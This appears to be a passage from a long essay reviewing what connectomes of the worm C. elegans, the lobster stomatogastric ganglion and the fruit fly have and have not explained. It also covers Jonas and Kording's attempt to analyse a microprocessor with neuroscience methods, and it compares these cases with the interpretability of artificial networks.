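White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them, in 1986. The work took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed electron micrographs.

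The neuroscientist Dmitri Chklovskii estimates that the team had done 90% of the work on the map and left some wiring along the body unfinished (interview in Middlebrooks, 2025, *Dmitri Chklovskii outlines how single neurons may act as their own optimal feedback controllers*). His student Beth Chen spent more than a year completing that wiring from the original images. In 2019, Cook and colleagues published corrected maps of both sexes. They estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of consecutive tissue slices it spanned.

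Only about 2,300 of the worm's 90,902 possible directed pairs of neurons, or 2.5%, are connected by a synapse. Having few neurons and sparse wiring does not seem to have made the worm easy to understand. Chklovskii expected it to be the "hydrogen atom of neuroscience", and his group applied every statistical method for networks that it could find. The group discovered patterns that other researchers later saw in mammals, but Chklovskii does not think this work brought any real progress on how the worm computes or produces behaviour.

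### What the diagram leaves out

A connectome records which neurons form synapses and roughly how large the synapses are. It often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, or how strongly and quickly it does so.

Whether each connection excites or inhibits can matter more than the wiring. Suppose a wiring diagram shows that neurons A and B connect to each other. The same diagram could describe three circuits that behave differently. If both connections excite, activity in one neuron can keep the other going, so the pair can hold a memory. If both inhibit, the more active neuron silences the other, and the pair works as a switch. If A excites B and B inhibits A, the pair may damp a signal or oscillate.

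Biologists can use the genes active in two neurons to guess whether the connection between them excites or inhibits, but the guess may be wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the molecules needed to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. Neuropeptides can also drift through the tissue to neurons that have no synapse with the sender, and a connectome does not show these signals.

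A single neuron in the diagram may also act as more than one computing unit. Chklovskii points out that worm neurons generally have no clear division into input and output branches. Different parts of one neuron can carry different signals and pass them on separately.

Finally, Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Earlier work cited in *Neural Interactome* found that worms share more than 75% of their connections. On either figure, a map of one worm's wiring only approximates another's.

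### Activating neurons one at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured directly how signals spread between neurons. The team engineered worms whose neurons contain two extra proteins. One makes a neuron respond to light, so a focused beam can activate a single cell. The other glows when calcium rises inside the cell, which is a sign of activity. The team held each worm still, activated a neuron for up to half a second, and watched the others for 30 seconds before moving to the next. They used 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and covered 23,433 directed pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head.

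Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed the team's strict test for a reliable response. Many of these pairs have no direct synapse, since signals could reach the second neuron through other neurons. A large fraction of the pairs that do have a direct synapse passed a separate test for the absence of a response.

The team simulated the network to find out what the anatomy would predict. They took connection strengths from the connectome, signs from gene activity, and timing from common assumptions. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, R² was below zero, which means the simulation's predictions were worse than giving every pair the average response. The team then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor.

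Signals that travel outside synapses explain part of the mismatch. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, but all three responded strongly. The responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, about as quickly as other pairs do.

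The engineered worms were not fully healthy and crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signalling may differ too. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could also explain some of the disagreement. But the silent synapses and RID's long-distance effects are visible in the measurements without any simulation.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped the routes that neuropeptides could take between neurons. It drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes a neuropeptide, the second makes a receptor for it, and both have branches in the same nerve bundle. This connected 34% of all possible pairs, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only 5% of the peptide connections ran between neurons that also share a chemical synapse. One pair of cell types, AVD and PQR, had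 18 combinations of peptide and receptor.

The map shows possible routes for chemical signals, but not which ones carry signals at a given moment. Still, a network that looks sparse in its wiring diagram may be dense once chemical signals are included. An artificial network has no such hidden routes, because its code contains every connection.

### Simulating the whole worm

In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) propose collecting enough data to simulate a complete worm. They would activate random combinations of neurons and learn a function that predicts each neuron's output from its inputs. They estimate that this would take about 900,000 seconds of recordings, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. In their test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, artificially activating neurons improved the predictions far more than recording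 for longer did.

To count as a success, the simulation would have to reproduce the worm's behaviour under a range of stimuli and disturbances. Haspel and colleagues call such prediction only a first step, after which researchers would experiment on the simulation to learn what its parts contribute. So after recording 90,000 worms, biologists would be in roughly the same position as an engineer who has just trained an artificial network, with a working model whose parts they still have to explain.

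Existing models achieve parts of this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation of 136 neurons with 14 kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. It makes a simulated body crawl in a realistic zigzag. The correlations between its neurons matched those in recordings with a mean squared error of 0.076. That is a good match, but a model can reproduce the correlations and still get the causes wrong, as Haspel and colleagues also warn.

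Also in 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms without using the wiring. The networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require data from roughly 8,400 worms.

The best evidence that the wiring matters comes from *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint from Andrew Leifer's laboratory, which also produced the 2023 atlas. The preprint first appeared in 2024 and has a version from May 2026. Its model is a linear system:

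x[t+1] = Ax[t] + input + noise

Here x lists the activity of every neuron, and A holds the strength of each neuron's direct effect on every other neuron. An entry of A is zero if the connectome has no synapse for that connection, and the other entries come from fitting the model to the recordings. Neurons without a shared synapse can still affect each other through other neurons. If one neuron passes on 0.5 of its activity to a second, and the second passes on 0.4 of its activity to a third, then a signal of 1 in the first becomes 0.2 in the third two steps later.

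The researchers tested the model on worms they had not used to fit it. Its score for predicting the neurons' responses was 92% of the best score possible given how much the responses vary between worms. This does not mean that 92% of its predictions were correct. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections beyond the connectome did not help.

The two models had different information, which helps explain why this result seems to contradict the 2023 one. The simulation with an R² below zero took its connection strengths from the anatomy, while the newer model learned them from measured activity. The choice of model matters too, because Randi and colleagues had also tried fitting strengths, with simplifying assumptions and less success. The wiring therefore seems to be a poor guide on its own but a very useful constraint when combined with recordings.

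The newer result also suggests that signals outside synapses make up a fairly small share of the average response. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that these signals may still be very important for particular connections.

By the standards set out in the first section, the model predicts the effects of interventions well. But it does not identify what any neuron is for, and it describes the worm as a long list of fitted strengths. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that people cannot tell from the model where the causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the worm that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system. Because the model is linear, doubling the input doubles the response, so it cannot represent a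 threshold.

Some models predict well without representing a circuit. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) links neural activity to the worm's posture, and can generate the worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats neurons as independent once the worm's behaviour is known. This assumption is reasonable for predicting movement, but it means the model cannot be used to determine which neurons drive which others. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

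### A reflex that biologists can explain

Biologists understand some of the worm's behaviours. For example, a worm backs away when something harmful touches its nose. The sensory neuron ASH detects the threat and excites two types of interneuron, AVA and AVD. These drive the A-type motor neurons, which make the worm crawl backward.

Several experiments support this account. Researchers activated ASH with light and recorded excitation in AVA and AVD years before the signalling atlas existed. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), the atlas's preprint, reports that its own measurements confirm both effects. Randi and colleagues also activated AVA in freely moving worms, which then reversed more often than ordinary worms did under the same light.

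The explanation meets all four standards for understanding. A person can trace the signal from nose to muscle, name the role of each neuron, predict what activating one of them will do, and state the whole explanation in three sentences. But it covers only the reflex and does not explain why an undisturbed worm backs up, because AVD is active during reversals that follow a stimulus but not during spontaneous ones.

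*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates the neurons that control the worm's movement, which are driven by over a hundred other neurons. The simulation reproduces the worm's seemingly random switching between crawling forward and backward. The results suggest that chemical synapses and gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons, play different roles in the switching.

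### Thirty neurons that move a stomach

Crabs and lobsters have a much smaller circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion, which biologists have studied for decades. Its neurons, about 30 in all, control the muscles of the stomach. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, repeatedly fire bursts in that order. In lobsters a cycle lasts about 1.5 seconds.

In outline, a pacemaker neuron called AB produces bursts on its own, and the PD neurons fire with it because they are electrically connected to it. AB and PD inhibit LP and PY, which fall silent. When the inhibition wears off, LP and PY rebound and start firing, LP before PY, until AB bursts again.

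Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, investigated how precisely the cells and synapses must be tuned to produce this rhythm. Their model had three cells: a pacemaker representing AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, giving 150 combinations. Of the model's seven synapses, four could each take five strengths and the three that lead to PY could each take six, giving 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. The researchers simulated every combination of cells and synapses, 20,250,000 circuits in all, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

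| Simulated circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the correct order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 realistic circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from 0 (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens (strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell). The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits. Even within groups of circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10% on all 15 measures, most synapses varied over the full range.

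Circuits with identical synapses could also behave very differently if their cells differed. In one circuit, LP fired continuously while the other two cells were silent. In another, PY fired only once every two cycles, and in a third, PY fired before LP.

### What this means for reading a network from its parameters

For six of the seven synapses, we could not tell from the synapse's strength alone whether a circuit produced the normal rhythm. The rhythm depends on how the strengths and the cells' properties combine. The spiking units described in the first section show a simple form of this. If we double all of a unit's input weights and its threshold, it spikes at the same times as before, so we can't interpret a weight of 0.8 without knowing the threshold. In the lobster model, the trade-offs involve many parameters at once and are harder to see.

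Prinz and colleagues found two rules that cover nearly all of the 452,516 working circuits: the pacemaker cell largely sets the speed of the rhythm, and the synapse from LP to PY must be weak. The circuits therefore do not each need a separate explanation. An analyst would find much more in common between them by describing them in terms of pacemakers, inhibition and rebound than by comparing their synapses.

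The model also omits two types of cell, reduces each neuron to a single compartment, and includes only a few possible strengths for each synapse. Requiring the circuits to keep working under changed conditions would rule some of them out. A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 different circuits with similar outputs and found that changes to the synapses disturbed the rhythm less than changes to the cells' own electrical properties did.

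### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

Even perfect measurements would describe the ganglion only under the conditions of the experiment. Chemicals called neuromodulators change the rhythm without changing the wiring. They can strengthen or weaken a synapse, or change how readily a cell rebounds from inhibition. Prinz and colleagues note that the pyloric circuit produces many patterns in response to different modulators. Randi and colleagues describe such chemicals as selecting a subset of connections from a set of possible circuits.

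Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded activity across the worm's brain and found that certain neurons there also change how they encode behaviour depending on the animal's state. A label such as "active when the worm turns" would be right for such a neuron in one state and wrong in another. Averages over many trials have the same weakness. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that averaged maps show what groups of neurons do in general, but not how neurons produce changes in behaviour over seconds or minutes.

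The LessWrong essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that the ganglion's mechanism may be horribly complicated, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. According to the essay, most useful things that brains do probably have a similarly simple description.

This is a good point about building machines, but it is less helpful for understanding a particular network. One line of code can reproduce the pyloric rhythm, but predicting how the rhythm changes after a dose of dopamine or the loss of a neuron requires knowing the mechanism.

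### How far the comparison with artificial networks goes

The worm is a poor example of a spiking network. Haspel and colleagues note that most of its neurons do not produce millisecond-scale spikes. Their voltages mostly rise and fall gradually, although Chklovskii mentions that some produce small calcium-based spikes. Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013), in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*, found that standard spiking models did not seem to fit these neurons. In this respect the worm is closer to a recurrent network with continuous values, so the difficulty of understanding it is not evidence against the idea that spikes make networks easier to interpret. The stomatogastric ganglion is a closer match to a spiking network because its neurons do spike.

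The bigger difference is in the data, because nobody has recorded the voltage of every neuron in a worm. Researchers infer activity from calcium, which changes more slowly than voltage, combine recordings from animals whose wiring differs, and take the connectome from yet other animals. An engineer with an artificial spiking network can read every weight, threshold and membrane potential exactly, restart the network from the same state as often as needed, and change one number at a time. Much of the difficulty of explaining the worm's nervous system comes from lacking this access. Work on the worm has shown that a wiring diagram is not enough to explain a nervous system, but not that a fully recorded artificial network would be hard to understand.

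The lobster simulations are more relevant here because Prinz and colleagues knew every parameter of all 20,250,000 simulated circuits and could rerun any of them. This made some circuits easy to explain. In two circuits where PY fired before LP, for example, the pacemaker inhibited LP mainly through a slow synapse and PY mainly through a fast one, so LP took longer to recover. For many other circuits, the researchers saw no immediately obvious explanation in the parameters, even though each circuit had only three cells.

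They surveyed millions of circuits without trying to explain each one, so a closer study might have succeeded. Their cells were also more complicated than the units in most artificial spiking networks, with eight types of electrical current each instead of a single leak and a threshold.

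## What the fruit fly's wiring diagram has and has not explained

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, yet biologists have done better at predicting what the fly's neurons do from its wiring. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, a female's with 139,255 neurons. Correcting the software's tracing to produce the first version took 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

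Newer maps include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a map of a female. The map of a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

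### Predicting feeding and grooming

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the female brain map into a spiking network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire units. All the units have the same threshold, leak and delay, with values from earlier studies. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, the model's only free parameter. Each connection is excitatory or inhibitory depending on the sending neuron's probable neurotransmitter, which software predicts from the microscope images.

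A unit rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. The effect of an incoming spike builds up over several milliseconds while the potential leaks, so one spike raises the potential by only about 0.04 millivolts per synapse. By the model's equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting unit fire. All units stay silent until the researchers activate some of them.

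When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team first tested this feeding response by activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and MN9 fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one simulation out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring. They then activated and silenced the most responsive units one at a time and found 47 that respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire, including 14 whose loss would reduce its firing by at least 20%.

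To test the model on real flies, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted:

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model predicted the effect correctly for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no lifting" would have been correct for 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. The more impressive result is that the model identified 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% held, or 84% excluding this screen.

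Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead inhibit feeding, but not enough to block the response to strong sugar. The researchers confirmed both predictions by activating the neurons in living flies.

Counting direct connections can mislead, as a prediction about grooming shows. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets JO-F activate it. The team had not yet tried this silencing in flies.

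The model also failed in ways that the researchers could partly explain. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, which helps drive MN9. Silencing Scapula may therefore release Roundup in a living fly, but Scapula is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, the chemical signals whose absence left the worm's wiring diagram so incomplete.

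### Does sparse activity make the fly easier to explain?

Even the strongest simulated sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 units, or 0.4%. This made important units much easier to find, because the researchers could test the 200 most active ones individually. But the activity is sparse partly because they assumed that every unit starts silent. That simplification made the model easier to analyse, but it also caused errors in some circuits, including the Phantom error.

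*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) gives another reason to hope that the brain can be explained piece by piece. In its model of the fly's neural dynamics, small groups of neurons act mostly independently, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others. But other analyses of the wiring have found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread widely. Only experiments that activate neurons in real flies can show how far the signals travel.

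### Predicting how neurons respond to motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) instead used training to find properties that the connectome doesn't record. The model covers 64 types of neuron that help the fly detect motion. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 free parameters, because all neurons of one type share their properties. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million connection strengths.

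The model's neurons do not spike, because many neurons in the early visual system don't. Each has a leaky voltage and passes on a signal that is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, much like a ReLU unit with memory. The researchers trained the network to estimate how things move in short videos. A second network decoded the estimate using only the fly model's activity at a single moment, so the fly model itself had to compare earlier and later images.

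The researchers trained the model without recordings of neural activity, so they could use recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions with the same wiring and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. One test was to predict whether each type of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32 types for which biologists knew the answer. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark ones.

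Untrained versions of the model, with the right wiring but random values for the 734 parameters, also accurately predicted the responses to brightening and darkening. They did poorly at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers, which required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

The trained model also explains how a T4 neuron detects direction. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion. It receives fast excitation from the centre of the small region it responds to and slower inhibition from just above the centre. Suppose an edge takes one time step to move between these two places, and inhibition arrives one step late. An upward-moving edge causes excitation at step 0 and inhibition at step 2, so the neuron has time to respond. A downward-moving edge reaches the upper place at step 0 and the centre at step 1, so both signals arrive at step 1 and cancel out. Experiments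 on real T4 neurons had found the same pattern of fast excitation and delayed, offset inhibition.

This explanation does well by the standards for understanding. A person can trace the signals, say what the inputs do, and predict that removing the delay would weaken the neuron's preference for upward motion. The explanation is much shorter than the list of 734 parameters. It came from a network without spikes, so finding it did not require spikes.

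### Identical wiring, different behaviour

The 50 trained versions did not all use the same mechanism. In some, T4c preferred upward motion, as in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The group that matched real flies had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below that of the group that preferred downward motion. Someone with only the connectome and the task would have had little reason to choose one of these two groups over the other.

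Lappalainen and colleagues traced the reversal to Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c. In real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening, but in the reversed models these responses were swapped. Recording from T4c alone is enough to reject those models, and so also to determine which response belongs to Mi4 and which to Mi9.

Two neurons can look the same in a wiring diagram but behave differently. Suppose each neuron excites itself, and its activity is multiplied at each time step by a number that depends on properties the connectome does not record. If the number is 0.5 for one neuron, a signal of 1 falls to 0.03 after five steps and soon fades. If the number is 1 for the other, the neuron holds the signal indefinitely.

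*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a general theory of this ambiguity. Beiran described the method in a 2024 seminar listed on World Wide, a site for research talks. A "student" network learns to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which represents the brain. The two networks have the same connections, but their neurons and synapses have different properties. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the connectome alone often does not determine how a network performs a task, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The theory helps researchers choose which neurons to record.

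Spiking models have this problem too. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) warn that realistic spiking models are "necessarily underconstrained" even when they include the best available data on connections.

Sparse connections do help in predicting a network's activity from its wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated them as brains with a known connectome. They then trained copies that had the same connections but learned their own connection strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching units was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. The sparser networks had fewer unknown strengths and so probably fewer ways to do the task.

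But when the copies also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. Sparse wiring is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know the strengths. An engineer can read every weight in an artificial network, so connection sparsity would have to make such a network easier to interpret in some other way.

### The fly's compass

Wiring can suggest what a circuit does before anyone records from it. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) predicts from connections alone that six types of neuron help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. Biologists still have to test such predictions. Their explanation of the fly's sense of direction, which combines wiring, theory and recordings, is one of the best for any neural circuit.

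The circuit is built around a ring of about 50 neurons. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded its activity while flies walked on a floating ball surrounded by a screen. At any moment, one group of neighbouring neurons was active. This "bump" of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, like the needle of a compass. It still followed the fly's turns in darkness, although errors built up, and it stayed in place while the fly stood still.

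The circuit has to do three things:

1. **Hold the bump.** Active neurons excite their neighbours and themselves through loops of connections, which keeps the bump going without outside input. Other neurons inhibit the rest of the ring, so that only one bump can survive.
2. **Move the bump.** Two sets of "shifting" neurons copy the bump and send it back to the ring slightly displaced, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly walks straight, the two sets balance. When it turns, one set becomes more active and pulls the bump to its side.
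3. **Correct the bump.** Neurons that respond to visual landmarks also connect to the ring. Their synapses change with experience, so that a familiar landmark moves the bump back to the right place after it has drifted.

A simplified ring might have eight positions, 45 degrees apart, with the bump at 90 degrees. The shifting neurons send signals to 45 and 135 degrees. If the signals are equal, the bump stays where it is. If a turn makes the signal to 135 degrees stronger, the neurons there become active and, through inhibition, silence those at 90, so the bump moves by one position. Eight such moves bring it back to where it started, just as eight 45-degree turns bring the fly back to its original heading.

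Theorists had the main idea long before anyone mapped the fly's connectome. In 1995, William Skaggs and colleagues proposed a similar ring, with shifting neurons for left and right turns, to explain how rats keep track of direction. Biologists therefore knew what to look for in the fly, and could use the connectome to identify which neurons make the displaced connections and which could provide the inhibition.

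Recordings supplied several facts that the wiring did not. They showed that the position of the bump represents the fly's heading and that turning changes the activity of the shifting neurons. They also showed that the loops are strong enough to hold a bump, which a diagram can leave open, as the example of a self-exciting neuron shows. Finally, they showed that no position on the ring stands for a fixed direction such as north. The same landmark can correspond to different positions in different flies, so even a perfect wiring diagram of the species would not be enough to read a particular fly's compass.

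Biologists have also tested the explanation by intervening in the circuit. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump, and the first one disappeared, as it should if the two compete through inhibition. The same year, Jonathan Green and colleagues found that stimulating the shifting neurons moved the bump predictably, and that the circuit needs these neurons to track the fly's heading properly in the dark.

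The explanation passes all four tests of understanding. A person can trace how a turn moves the bump, name what each group of neurons does, and predict the effect of an intervention. The explanation also fits in one sentence: the ring keeps a running total of the fly's turns and corrects it using landmarks.

The neurons in this circuit spike, but the explanation refers to how active groups of neurons are, not to individual spikes, so it would work equally well for a ring of continuous units. Shiu and colleagues note that a leaky integrate-and-fire model has also reproduced the ring's behaviour. The circuit is easy to interpret largely because its neurons form a circle, as do the headings they represent. Training gives an artificial network, spiking or not, no particular reason to arrange its units to match what they represent.

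### Virtual flies

In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest technical description. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and updates Shiu and colleagues' brain model. It then uses the activity of a few output neurons to send the body commands such as "turn" or "walk forward". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, convert these commands into leg movements.

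In Eon's virtual fly, the team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and Eon uses only a handful. The virtual fly also includes Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but Eon calls that model's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affects behaviour. Eon warns against treating the virtual fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

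Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right, because a flexible enough trained controller can produce useful behaviour from the wrong brain. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint showed that a network based on the worm's connectome could control a fly's virtual body, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported. Worms have no legs, so training must have supplied much of the skill needed to coordinate the fly's six.

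The release of the male connectome in September 2026 led to many more demonstrations, including fly brains that appeared to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault checked the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said the system was overtrained on one song and made little use of its visual input.

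A model shown at the Society for Neuroscience's 2026 meeting offers better evidence. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes how Mason McGill and colleagues connected each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the nervous system. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. Unlike a video of realistic walking, these tests compare what happens inside the model with what happens inside a fly.

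### A working copy is not an explanation

We could simulate a fly perfectly without understanding how its brain works. Anyone can make an exact copy of a trained transformer by copying a file, but the copy is just as hard to understand as the original, and making it passes none of the four tests of understanding.

A simulated copy makes experiments faster. Shiu and colleagues could silence 200 neurons one by one in simulation, which would have taken far longer in living flies. Engineers can already silence neurons this way in any artificial network, spiking or dense.

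A simulation can reproduce a circuit's behaviour without explaining it, as happened with the grooming circuit. The simulation correctly showed that JO-F neurons barely activate aBN1, but the researchers had a possible explanation only after they found the three inhibitory neurons in between and ran the model without them.

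## Testing analysis methods on machines whose workings are known

Biologists who study a worm or a fly have no known answer to check their results against. They can, however, test their methods on a machine that engineers already understand and see whether the methods recover what the engineers know. A method that fails on the machine might still work on a brain, but its users would need to explain why the brain should be easier to analyze.

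In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio that has about a hundred components. They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that the radio needs a long metal part. Another would find radios that work without that part but need one made of graphite. Both would be right, because a switch determines which part the radio uses.

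Experiments like these could find a burnt-out component, because it looks different, but would probably miss a badly tuned one, which looks normal and has normal connections. Lazebnik thought biologists' main problem was the lack of a precise language. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so any engineer can calculate what the circuit will do, whereas a typical biologist's diagram has arrows between names and no quantities.

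### A processor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this kind of test on a real processor, the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, so Jonas and Kording had far more complete data than anyone has for a brain.

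The researchers used three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the researchers studied only the first ten seconds of each.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on a unit that contains an eight-bit adder. The adder is built from one-bit adders, each one-bit adder from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

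### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

In one experiment, they damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Even if Donkey Kong is the only tested game that fails without a certain transistor, that transistor is not specific to Donkey Kong, because transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. Suppose that damage to one transistor stops an adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The adder still gets 3 + 4 = 7 right, because that sum needs no such carry, but it now gives 1 instead of 17 for 9 + 8. If only Donkey Kong needs this carry while starting up, only Donkey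 Kong fails. The transistor's function is to carry a digit, which an untested game may also need.

The test stopped at the first frame, so some of the 1,565 transistors whose loss changed nothing could still matter later in a game or in other programs.

### What the other methods found

Jonas and Kording had earlier used an algorithm to sort transistors into types by their connections. They applied it to a part of the chip that contains three of its registers, which are small stores for numbers. The algorithm correctly grouped transistors that hold a value between clock ticks, and others that mostly reverse a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the processor computes.

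Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some property, such as the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting brightness. Their rates probably varied with brightness because both differed between stages of the game.

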